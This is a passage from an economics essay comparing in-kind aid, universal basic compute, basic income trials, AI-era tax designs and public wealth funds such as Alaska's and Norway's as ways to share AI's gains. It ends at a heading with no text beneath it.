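Help in kind can also go mainly to the people who need it, even when a government can't tell who is poor. Everyone has a reason to claim a cash benefit, but few rich people will apply for a very small flat. Currie and Gahvari call this self-targeting. It works badly for AI, because income only weakly predicts how much people value it. Wealthier Koreans may well keep their paid subscriptions and ignore a service that is 90% as good, but many poor people won't use it either. Nam reports that only 44.5% of the population uses generative AI. Cash would also reach people who don't use it.

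### Food boxes in Mexico

When the state supplies a good, it can lower the price for everyone who still buys it. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) tests this using an experiment that the Mexican government ran from late 2003. The experiment randomly assigned 208 poor villages to three groups. In half of the villages, poor households received a monthly box of food, including rice, beans, oil and tinned fish. In a quarter they received 150 pesos a month in cash, and in the rest they received nothing. About 89% of households qualified, so a lot of food or money arrived at once in each village that received aid.

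In the villages that got boxes, prices of the foods in the box fell by 3.7% compared with the villages that got nothing. Prices hardly changed in the villages that got cash. The 3–4% price gap between the box and cash villages lasted throughout the period studied, 8 to 22 months after the programme began.

Nearly all of the effect came from the poorer, smaller and more remote villages, partly because few shops competed there. The researchers use a standard model in which N shops each pay c for a good, and d is the price at which nobody would buy it:

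**price = (d + Nc) / (N + 1)**

Suppose d is 100 and c is 10. A single shop charges 55. If free boxes reduce d to 90, it charges 50, which is 9% less. With 20 shops, the price is 14.3 without the boxes and 13.8 with them, a fall of only 3%.

One drawback was that households would have bought only 116 pesos' worth of the box's contents anyway, while the whole box would have cost 206 pesos in the village shops. They ate another 35 pesos' worth and apparently resold the remaining 55. Assuming that households valued the 90 pesos' worth they wouldn't have bought at a third of its price, Cunha and colleagues estimated that the whole box was worth 146 pesos to them.

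The state could offer this at a reasonable cost because it bought in bulk, at about 27% below village prices. Their figures allow a rough comparison per household per month:

| Pesos | Food box | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the food or payment | 150 | 150 |
| Cost of distribution | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the household | 146 | 150 |
| Further gain from lower prices, less developed villages only | about 21 | 0 |

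Cash was better in the better-connected villages, since it cost less to deliver and was worth slightly more. In the less developed villages, the boxes were better for people who buy food, although the estimates of the price effects there are imprecise. Shopkeepers and farmers there lost from the lower prices.

AI companies look more like the shops in the better-connected villages. They sell worldwide and their prices are already falling by a factor of 13 a year, so an extra 4% would hardly matter. The effect on prices also depends on whether the state adds supply. South Korea's scheme does, because it pays for additional services, but Malta's subscriptions and Frazier's tokens add to demand for what companies already sell. The Mexican case applies much better to housing. If a government builds homes in a town with few vacancies, other tenants' rents may fall, while a cash housing benefit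 could push them up.

Buying in bulk could save money on AI, as it did on food. An AI model costs a lot to develop but much less to run for each extra user. If development costs $1 billion and each user costs $10 a year, the average cost per user is $1,010 with one million users and $20 with 100 million. But the largest AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, more than a model made for one country is likely to attract. Economies of scale are therefore a better reason for a government to negotiate a discount than to develop its own model.

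### Vouchers in Indonesia

How the state delivers help can matter as much as what it gives. Indonesia switched from distributing subsidised rice to poor households to giving them electronic vouchers for rice and eggs, which they could spend with a network of private agents. The government randomly chose which of 105 districts would switch first so that Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues could compare them in *Electronic Food Vouchers* (2023).

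Households that were supposed to get help received 46% more of it in the voucher districts. Among the poorest 15%, poverty fell by 20%. People also got better rice and ate more eggs. The vouchers were worth about as much as the rice, and the researchers attribute the improvement to local distributors following the programme's rules more closely. *Financial Spillover Effects from Electronic Government Transfers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) found that the switch to vouchers had no detectable effect on households' use of other financial services.

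This comparison covered only two kinds of in-kind help, so it doesn't show whether cash would have done better still. AI accounts don't have the same delivery problem, because a government can credit them directly. The more useful lesson for AI is that recipients could choose where to spend their vouchers. Frazier's tokens would let people leave a company whose AI was poor or whose terms got worse, while people given a subscription to a single service would have to put up with it or pay for another.

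### Universal basic compute

In 2024 Altman suggested on the All-In podcast that universal basic compute might replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and TechSpot quotes him as saying "they can use it, they can resell it, they can donate it".

An allotment of computing power that people can easily resell is equivalent to a cash payment. Suppose it sells for $100 a month. Someone who has little use for AI can sell it for $100, and someone who needs all of it saves the $100 she would otherwise have spent on computing power. Currie and Gahvari make the same point about any in-kind transfer that people can resell. Altman said in the same interview that "if you could just give people money, they would make good decisions".

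However, the payment would change with the price of computing power, and the effect would depend on what the allotment promised. The state could guarantee a fixed capability, such as enough computing power to run a tutor of today's standard for 50 hours a month. If the price of that capability fell 13-fold a year, an allotment that sold for $100 would sell for about $8 a year later and 59 cents the year after. A family that used the tutor would still get the same tutoring, but one that sold its allotment to help with the rent would lose almost all of that income. The guarantee would soon be worth little even to the family using the tutor, because after a year anyone could buy the same computing power for about $8.

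The other version would give each person a fixed share of all computing power used for AI. Its resale value would then depend on how much AI work people and firms bought as well as on the price:

**new value = old value × growth in AI work sold / fall in price**

With a 13-fold fall in price, an allotment that first sold for $100 would be worth this much a year later:

| Growth in AI work sold | Fixed capability | Fixed share |
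|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $8 | $38 |
| 13-fold | $8 | $100 |
| 20-fold | $8 | $154 |

A fixed share of computing power behaves more like equity, since its value rises when the world spends more on AI. That would help a worker who lost her job because firms were spending more on AI and less on staff. It would have to be a share of all computing power, because a share of GPT-7 alone would lose its value if customers moved to a rival's model. Frazier also objects that a share of GPT-7 alone would leave a single private company in control.

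It also differs from a shareholding because compute holders would receive a share of sales rather than profits. Suppose AI companies have revenue of $100 billion and costs of $80 billion, leaving a profit of $20 billion. If they must give citizens 10% of their computing power, they lose $10 billion of sales but still have to run the machines, so their profit halves. The scheme would in effect be a 10% tax on revenue, and companies would probably build fewer data centres.

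A government could ban resale so that people kept their access to AI and large firms didn't buy it up. But then people couldn't sell their allotment to pay bills, and officials would have to check who was really using it.

Even with resale, people would receive little money for a long time. If sales of AI computing power in the United States reached $1 trillion a year and citizens held 10% of it, each of about 340 million people would get $294 a year. Paying everyone $12,000 a year from the same share would require annual sales of about $41 trillion, more than the entire American economy now produces in a year.

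## Regular cash payments to everyone

A universal basic income gives people money to spend as they choose. If they received computing power instead, they would have to sell it, at whatever the price was that month, before they could pay the rent with it.

Suppose the family with free AI services in the first example has two adults, and each starts receiving $1,000 a month. The family can now pay the extra $6,000 in rent without cutting back. If the job ends, its exposure is $11,000 instead of $35,000, leaving aside the taxes that fund the scheme.

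### The case for cash

Nobody knows what will be scarce in an economy full of AI. It could be housing, electricity, hands-on care or something nobody worries about today. Officials who draw up a list of free services have to guess, and the list can be out of date within a few years. A family with cash can spend it on rent this year and on a carer for a grandparent the next.

Cash payments are also cheap to administer, especially if everyone gets them. The state needs a list of people and a way to pay them, and no one has to check who is poor. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes how such checks exclude some of the neediest people. Some never apply because applicants have to queue and may feel humiliated, and officials wrongly reject others.

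Means tests also reduce the reward for working. If a benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who takes a job paying $10,000 is only $5,000 better off. A universal payment doesn't shrink as earnings rise, although the taxes that fund it may also reduce the reward for working.

The drawback is that the money is split among many more people. With $100 billion, a government could give $10,000 each to 10 million poor adults or about $370 to every adult in America. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, critics worry that a basic income could increase inequality. That could happen if it replaced benefits that now go mainly to the poor.

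### Musk's "universal high income"

A basic income is meant to cover essentials. Since late 2023, Elon Musk has instead called for a "universal high income", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026). He expects AI and robots to produce enough for everyone to live well without working. At Davos in January 2026, he described AI and robotics as "the path to abundance for all", but Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little about how the income would work.

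In April, Musk called for "checks issued by the Federal government" in a post that Fox Business quotes in *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He said the checks wouldn't cause inflation because output would grow by far more than the money supply. The two-sentence post doesn't mention an amount or a tax.

Musk's reference to the money supply suggests that the government might create the money rather than collect it in taxes. If each dollar changes hands as often as before, then

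**new price level / old price level = growth factor of money / growth factor of output**

America has about 270 million adults, so paying each $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The money supply, broadly measured, is roughly $23 trillion. Funding the payments with newly created money would increase it by 14% in the first year, and output would have to grow by the same percentage to keep prices level. At $5,000 a month, which is closer to a high income, output would have to grow by about 70%.

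Even then, only the average price would stay level. Robots can make more furniture much faster than they can create land to build on, so rents could double while other prices fell. Widerquist (2026) considers Musk's prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

### Trials in Kenya

The largest trial of a basic income is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 195 villages in 2018. Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom helped to found the charity, assigned villages at random to four groups:

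| Group | Villages | Adults paid | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term income | 44 | about 5,000 | $22.50 a month for 12 years |
| Short-term income | 80 | about 8,800 | $22.50 a month for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | about 8,800 | $500 in two instalments |
| Comparison | 100 | none | nothing |

The researchers surveyed the villages around the end of 2019, when all three paid groups had received about the same amount. Any differences between these groups therefore came from when people got the money and how much more they expected to receive.

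In the villages with a long-term income, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25% and their combined earnings, before counting the family's own labour, nearly doubled. People worked as many hours as before, but spent fewer of them working for wages on other people's farms and more in their own businesses. Wages rose, people ate better and fewer were depressed.

The lump sum did at least as much for business as the 12-year income, but less for mental health. The two-year income had noticeably smaller effects on business than either. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which a good investment has a large start-up cost. Suppose a market stall costs $300. Someone with a lump sum can buy it immediately. Someone who saves half of a $22.50 monthly payment needs 27 months, and a two-year income has stopped by then. Someone with a 12-year income still has almost ten years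 of payments left to spend on stock, or to live on if the stall fails. Consistent with this explanation, people on the long-term income were far more likely to join savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the pooled money.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid arrived. The payments still modestly reduced hunger, sickness and depression.

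Another Kenyan experiment measured how cash payments affect the recipients' neighbours. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. Two-thirds of the villages received money in some clusters and one-third in others, so the researchers could see how spending spread between villages.

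Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar of aid raised local economic activity by about $2.50. The researchers estimate that households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on local goods and work. The people who earned those 76 cents then spent 58 cents locally, and so on. If this continued forever, the spending would total $3.17, so an increase of $2.50 within a few years is plausible.

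Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, although the payments were worth over 15% of the local economy. Egger and colleagues suggest this was because many businesses could sell more without hiring anyone. A typical shop was staffed only by its owner, and the average business outside farming had fewer than two customers an hour.

Regular cash payments may raise land prices because the supply of land can't easily grow to meet demand. In a basic income trial, Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, but people's estimates of their land's value rose by more than the cash they had received. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements. The rest may have come from people expecting buyers to pay more for land in these villages. If a national payment had the same effect in cities, landowners would gain and tenants would lose part of the payment to higher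 rent.

### Trials in the United States and Germany

The best American evidence comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit backed by Sam Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment was equal to about 40% of that income.

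Recipients and their partners each worked one or two hours less a week. In a January 2026 revision, the researchers estimate that recipients' other income fell by $1,800 a year and the share of them working or looking for work fell by 4.1 percentage points. Their 2024 estimates were $1,500 and 2 percentage points. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so it ended up about 72 cents better off.

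Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Those without a job stayed out of work 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but didn't find better jobs as a result. Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services and saved little.

Recipients' stress and food insecurity fell in the first year but returned to about the control group's level in the second and third. OpenResearch, quoted in Futurism, concluded that cash alone can't solve problems like chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing. Someone who gets $1,000 a month can outbid another tenant for a flat, but the payment doesn't add any flats to the town.

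In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues (2025) followed 122 people who lived alone and received €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as the comparison group did, but were more satisfied with their lives. With so few recipients, a fall of an hour a week would be hard to tell from chance. The recipients also started with middle incomes, whereas most of the Americans were poor.

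### What short trials leave open

Someone who gets $1,000 a month for three years has a good reason to keep her job, because she will need it when the payments end. A permanent payment might lead more people to stop working. It might also lead more people to start businesses, as the 12-year income did in Kenya.

A payment to every adult might push up rents in Dallas, an effect that a thousand recipients spread over parts of two states are too few to have. The trials also relied on outside money. In the area Egger and colleagues studied, foreign donors funded all the payments, so nobody nearby had to spend less. A government that taxes one town to pay another would raise spending in the second and lower it in the first.

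The trials provide the least evidence about life after large job losses. Recipients in Texas and Illinois could find work, and low wages were rising fast at the time. Most of them had other income besides the $12,000 a year, but it might be the only income for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

On the other hand, if AI can do most jobs, output depends less on whether people keep working. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, cite earlier research which found that a work requirement for the payments is then justified only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as contact with others or structure in their day.

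The 12-year payments in Kenya come closest to testing a permanent income. GiveDirectly's *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* (2023) announced further surveys after seven and twelve years. Iran and Alaska have paid nearly their whole populations for much longer, but Alaska's dividend, $1,606 in 2019, is too small to live on.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The $3.2 trillion a year for American adults is about 10% of the country's GDP of roughly $32 trillion, and nearly 60% of federal revenue of roughly $5.6 trillion. Korinek and Lockwood put all American taxes, including state and local ones, at about 25% of GDP. Funding the payments entirely through taxes would raise that to 35%, close to the average for rich countries. Cancelling other benefits would reduce the cost, but people who now receive more than $1,000 a month from them, such as many pensioners, would lose out.

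Most people would get the payment and also pay some of the tax, so the gross cost overstates how much money changes hands. Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a tax on all of it would need a rate of 10% divided by two-thirds, or 15%. Adults would then gain or lose according to how much they buy:

| Yearly purchases before tax | Tax at 15% | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
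| $40,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | −$18,000 |

In practice the rate would have to be higher. Consumption in the national accounts includes medical care that governments and insurers pay for, and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Both would be hard to tax.

### Taxing consumption first and capital later

Today's governments depend heavily on taxing wages, which is a problem if wages are about to shrink. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise:

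**maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))**

α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 50%, a labour tax can raise at most 40% of GDP. This maximum falls to 26% when the labour share is 30%, and to 9.5% when it is 10%. Raising that 9.5% would take a tax rate of 95%, and it still wouldn't fund payments of $1,000 a month.

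Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption instead, as long as people do most of the consuming. A consumption tax at a constant rate works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25% rate would cut what both workers and shareholders can buy by a fifth. A worker's $50,000 salary would buy goods worth $40,000 before tax, and a shareholder's $1 million would buy goods worth $800,000.

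The tax doesn't make saving less worthwhile. Someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 now, or invest the money at 5% and buy goods worth $84 next year, which is still 5% more. A 40% tax on investment income would reduce that gain to 3%, so people would invest less and the economy would grow more slowly.

Growiec and colleagues object that consumption taxes are regressive, because poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do. If the revenue funds an equal payment to everyone, the scheme as a whole still favours the poor, as the table shows. But the very rich pay the tax only on what they spend. An owner who makes $100 million a year and spends $2 million would pay $300,000 under a 15% tax, or 0.3% of her income.

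Korinek and Lockwood describe a second stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax capital. Taking more each year would leave less capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%.

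Suppose AI capital worth $100 billion grows to $120 billion in a year before tax. A 4% tax gives people $4.8 billion and leaves the capital 15% larger than at the start of the year. A 10% tax gives them $12 billion but leaves the capital only 8% larger. If the growth and tax rates stay the same, the 4% tax pays more each year than the 10% tax from about the fifteenth year. Under a different standard assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best rate rises to about 11%.

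At either stage, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax income from things in fixed supply, such as land and radio frequencies. Land can't be moved to avoid a tax. If a basic income pushed up rents, a land tax could recover some of the money from landlords and help fund the next round of payments.

### Token taxes

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI use directly by adding a percentage to what AI companies charge for tokens. At 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies or data centres would get revenue too.

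A company might under-report its tokens, so the firm that owns the computers would check the count from outside. If that failed, the state would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the system from the inside. The researchers also want rates to vary by model and language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. They say that models people run on their own machines remain an unsolved problem.

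Irwin and colleagues would apply the tax only to final consumers, so it could fund a large payment only if people spent a lot on AI. At a rate of 10%, giving every adult $100 a year would require average spending of $1,000 per adult per year, and giving them $1,000 a month would require $120,000 per year. A percentage tax on bills would also raise nothing from free accounts.

The tax would exempt a company that replaced its call centre with AI agents, which may seem perverse if the aim is to compensate people who lose their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood support the exemption because taxing what firms use in production makes them less efficient. A general consumption tax would still raise money when customers bought the company's products. They therefore class token taxes as consumption taxes, and taxes on owning computers or robots as capital taxes, which they would mostly keep for the second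 stage. Other researchers doubt that governments could define a robot for tax purposes, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Auctioning permits for computing power and robots

A government could instead limit the number of AI chips and robots and sell the right to use them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes this in a plan to slow AI down, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the chip supply, and governments would auction permits. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that most of the fees would go to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend".

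An auction can raise a lot of money because the limit on robots makes permits scarce. Suppose a government allows one million robots, and each could earn its owner $30,000 a year more than it costs. Companies will bid close to $30,000 for a yearly permit, and the government will collect nearly $30 billion a year. Without a limit, companies would keep adding robots until competition had removed most of the extra profit, and the gain would go to customers as lower prices.

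So the dividend comes partly at the expense of people who would otherwise have bought cheaper robot services. The AI Futures Project wants the limit mainly for safety. Once a government has decided to set a limit, selling the permits is much better for households than giving them to companies free. The fee takes profit that exists only because of the limit, so it needn't discourage investment more than the limit already does.

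The plan assumes extraordinary growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Benzinga gives $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. The plan also requires both countries to find nearly all existing chips, because anyone with unlicensed chips could avoid the fee and the safety rules.

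### Altman's objection and indexed payments

Altman supported basic income for years, but in 2026 he said he no longer believed in it as much. According to JBizNews, he told The Atlantic that "everybody's got to participate in the upside" and that a fixed cash payment would be useful but wouldn't achieve this. His alternative is "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

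A fixed payment shrinks relative to a growing economy. If output grew by 10% a year, it would be 2.6 times as large after ten years, and a payment that began at 10% of GDP would have fallen to less than 4%. But a law can raise the payment automatically, which economists call indexation. How well the payment keeps up depends heavily on the choice of index.

Suppose that over those ten years the labour share falls from 60% to 20% and the population stays the same. A payment that starts at $12,000 a year would then be worth the following in today's money:

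| Rule for raising the payment | Value after ten years |
|---|---|
| None, with prices rising 3% a year | $8,900 |
| In line with prices | $12,000 |
| In line with total wages | $10,400 |
| In line with output | $31,100 |
| In line with capital income | $62,300 |

If payments were indexed to wages, as many pensions are, people would become slightly poorer while the economy more than doubled. Indexing payments to capital income would give people a larger share of the gains than indexing them to output, because capital's share of income doubles from 40% to 80%. The AI Futures Project's dividend is tied to the production of computing power, so it would also grow with AI.

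A payment can rise with output without higher tax rates if what is taxed grows as fast as output. To keep up with a payment tied to capital income, the government would need to tax capital or the income from it. Such a payment would also fall when profits fell, possibly as people were losing their jobs. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum payment that rises with prices, but the government would need savings or loans to fund it in bad years.

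Indexation therefore addresses Altman's point about the upside without giving anyone shares. But it can't provide an asset that people could sell or borrow against, and a later government could change the index. Weeks, by contrast, worries that schemes run by technology companies would make people dependent on those companies. She would rather have legislatures redistribute the money through progressive taxes.

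## A public fund that owns shares in AI companies

Alaska and Norway each invest oil money in a sovereign wealth fund, through which the state holds shares on behalf of its residents. Altman now prefers this kind of collective ownership to a fixed payment. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, such a fund would return some of it to the public without legislators having to raise a tax each time profits grew.

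The hard part is getting the shares. A government can buy them with oil revenue, taxes or borrowed money, accept them as a gift, or tax companies in shares. Buying half of the leading AI companies would cost about $7 trillion at the valuations American politicians were using in mid-2026, more than the federal government collects in a year. The AI proposals therefore rely mostly on gifts or a tax.

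Next, someone has to decide how much of the fund to pay out each year. Roughly,

**next year's fund = this year's fund × (1 + real return − payout rate)**

Suppose a $100 billion fund earns a real return (its return after inflation) of 4% a year. If it pays out 3% a year, it grows by 1% a year and is worth about $164 billion in today's money after 50 years. If it pays out 5%, people get more at first, but the fund shrinks to about $61 billion.

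Shares usually also carry votes, for instance on who sits on a company's board. The fund's managers can use these votes to seek higher profits or to pursue other aims, such as safety or jobs.

### Alaska

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for the right to drill at Prudhoe Bay, and the state spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026), the fund is now worth $91.9 billion. That is about $124,000 per resident.

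Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, wanted every Alaskan to have a personal reason to defend the fund. Since 1982 nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, children included, has been able to claim a yearly dividend. The formula in state law is

**dividend = ½ × 21% × the fund's income over five years / number of recipients**

Income here includes profits on assets the fund has sold, but not price gains on assets it still holds. If the fund earns $20 billion over five years, 21% of that is $4.2 billion. Half of this, shared among 600,000 people, is $3,500 each.

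The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. Because the state had no untreated group, they compared it with a weighted mix of other states where employment had followed a similar path before 1982. Their 2022 paper found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people did work less, but that Alaskans spent their dividends locally, which created work for others. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked less, but the trial had too few of them in any one place to detect whether their spending created work. It also paid many times the usual dividend, which may help explain the different result.

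The legislature followed the formula until oil prices fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, and it depended on oil for most of its budget. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each Alaskan got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, whatever the formula produces. In 2018 legislators began drawing a set percentage of the fund's average value, now 5%, to pay for both dividends and government. They didn't settle how to divide the money, so they argue about the split every year.

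Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's 2018 election for governor after promising to restore full dividends. The next year he vetoed more than $400 million of state spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. He restored some of the money after protests and a campaign to remove him from office, and the dividend stayed at about half of what the formula would have paid.

| Year | Payment per person | Background |
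|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 1984 | $331 | The smallest so far |
| 2008 | $3,269 | Includes a $1,200 rebate while oil was expensive |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last dividend under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Walker's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Set by the legislature, as in every later year |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices; includes energy relief |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes energy relief |
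| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the legislature set this year's amounts in House Bill 263. After inflation, the $1,000 dividend buys less than a third of what the first one did. In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026), a financial adviser gives advice suited to a bonus rather than an income: spending a third of the money, saving a third and splurging with the rest.

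Alaska News reports that the fund returned 12.42% in its latest financial year and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. A $1,000 dividend for nearly 600,000 people takes about a sixth of a sum that size. The rest pays for schools, police and other services, and lets the state do without an income tax.

Cutting the dividend costs everyone the same amount, so it is hardest on the poor. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley (2026) argues that investment income helps families cope with higher prices, but that most have little of it. In 2024 American households in the middle fifth by income received about $1,300 in interest, dividends and rent, compared with $10,200 in the top fifth. An Alaskan family of four gets $4,800 this year from the dividend and energy relief.

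### Norway

Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion. That is about $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns part of many oil and gas fields, and holds two-thirds of the shares in Equinor, the largest producer. It puts its net income from all three into the fund.

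Under a guideline Norway adopted in 2001, the government may spend, on average over the years, the fund's expected real return. The government first estimated this return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Three percent of $2 trillion is $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 per person in Norway.

The money Norway withdraws from its oil fund goes into the ordinary government budget rather than directly to citizens. It has recently covered between a fifth and a quarter of government spending, including hospitals, pensions and universities. Norway already had high taxes and extensive public services when the oil money arrived, so it could use the fund to keep paying for those services. The government also worried that spending oil money too fast would push up wages and prices at home and hurt other exporters, which is also why the fund invests only abroad.

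Norway's central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, and it publishes its votes before annual meetings. The fund is not allowed to own more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, so it can't control one by itself. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies. In 2025 its largest holdings included Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, so Norwegians already have a public stake in AI.

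A Norwegian who loses her job still has free hospital care and can claim unemployment benefit, but she gets no monthly income from the fund. The services may also be harder to cut than Alaska's dividend. Alaska's legislature can save $600 million by lowering the amount of the dividend, while a government that wants to spend less on services has to choose which hospital or pension to cut.

### The Sanders bill

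In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would make large AI companies give half their stock to a new federal fund. Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own a share of the result.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robots. They would have to pay it in new shares. For example, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would take half of the AI part.

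Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value over that year, less running costs. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, and it allows spending on things like healthcare, education and housing as well as direct payments. Congress would decide the split each year, as Alaska's legislature does. Under Alaska's current split, about a sixth would go to direct payments, or around $170 per person.

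A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose as many of each company's directors as the fund's stake allowed. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, but a party that controlled both chambers would write all the lists. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

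The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that the directors could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. Blocking such decisions might protect a household's wages better than any dividend would, but it would leave less to pay out whenever it reduced profits.

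According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. In mid-August it still had only one sponsor and was before the Senate Finance Committee (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026).

### OpenAI, Trump and Anthropic

The same April paper in which OpenAI calls for access to AI also proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, "including those not invested in financial markets". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had discussed donating 1% to 5% of its equity to start such a fund, and that talks with the White House had gone on for over a year. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* cites a July Financial Times report that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies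 to give 5% too.

President Trump likes the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American public in June, as quoted in Lichtenberg's (2026) *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. In February 2025, he had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and his administration has since taken stakes in steel, rare earth and chip companies. But it has no formal fund to hold these stakes, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a president can't create one by executive order.

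Sanders lists Anthropic as a supporter of AI wealth funds, which overstates its position. The claim is based on a 2025 Anthropic document that surveys policies for different speeds of economic change. It lists national funds with stakes in AI among the ideas for very rapid change, alongside new taxes. In a June 2026 essay that Roll Call quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that income support might become necessary for much of the workforce. He suggested taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to pay for it, and mentioned "universal capital accounts" as another option.

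In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes internal controls, audits and board oversight. Neither article mentions a public stake in the companies, so the accord seems to be separate from the talks about a 5% stake. It is unclear what has happened to those talks since July.

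### What each person would get

The proposals differ so much in scale that it's worth working out the payments:

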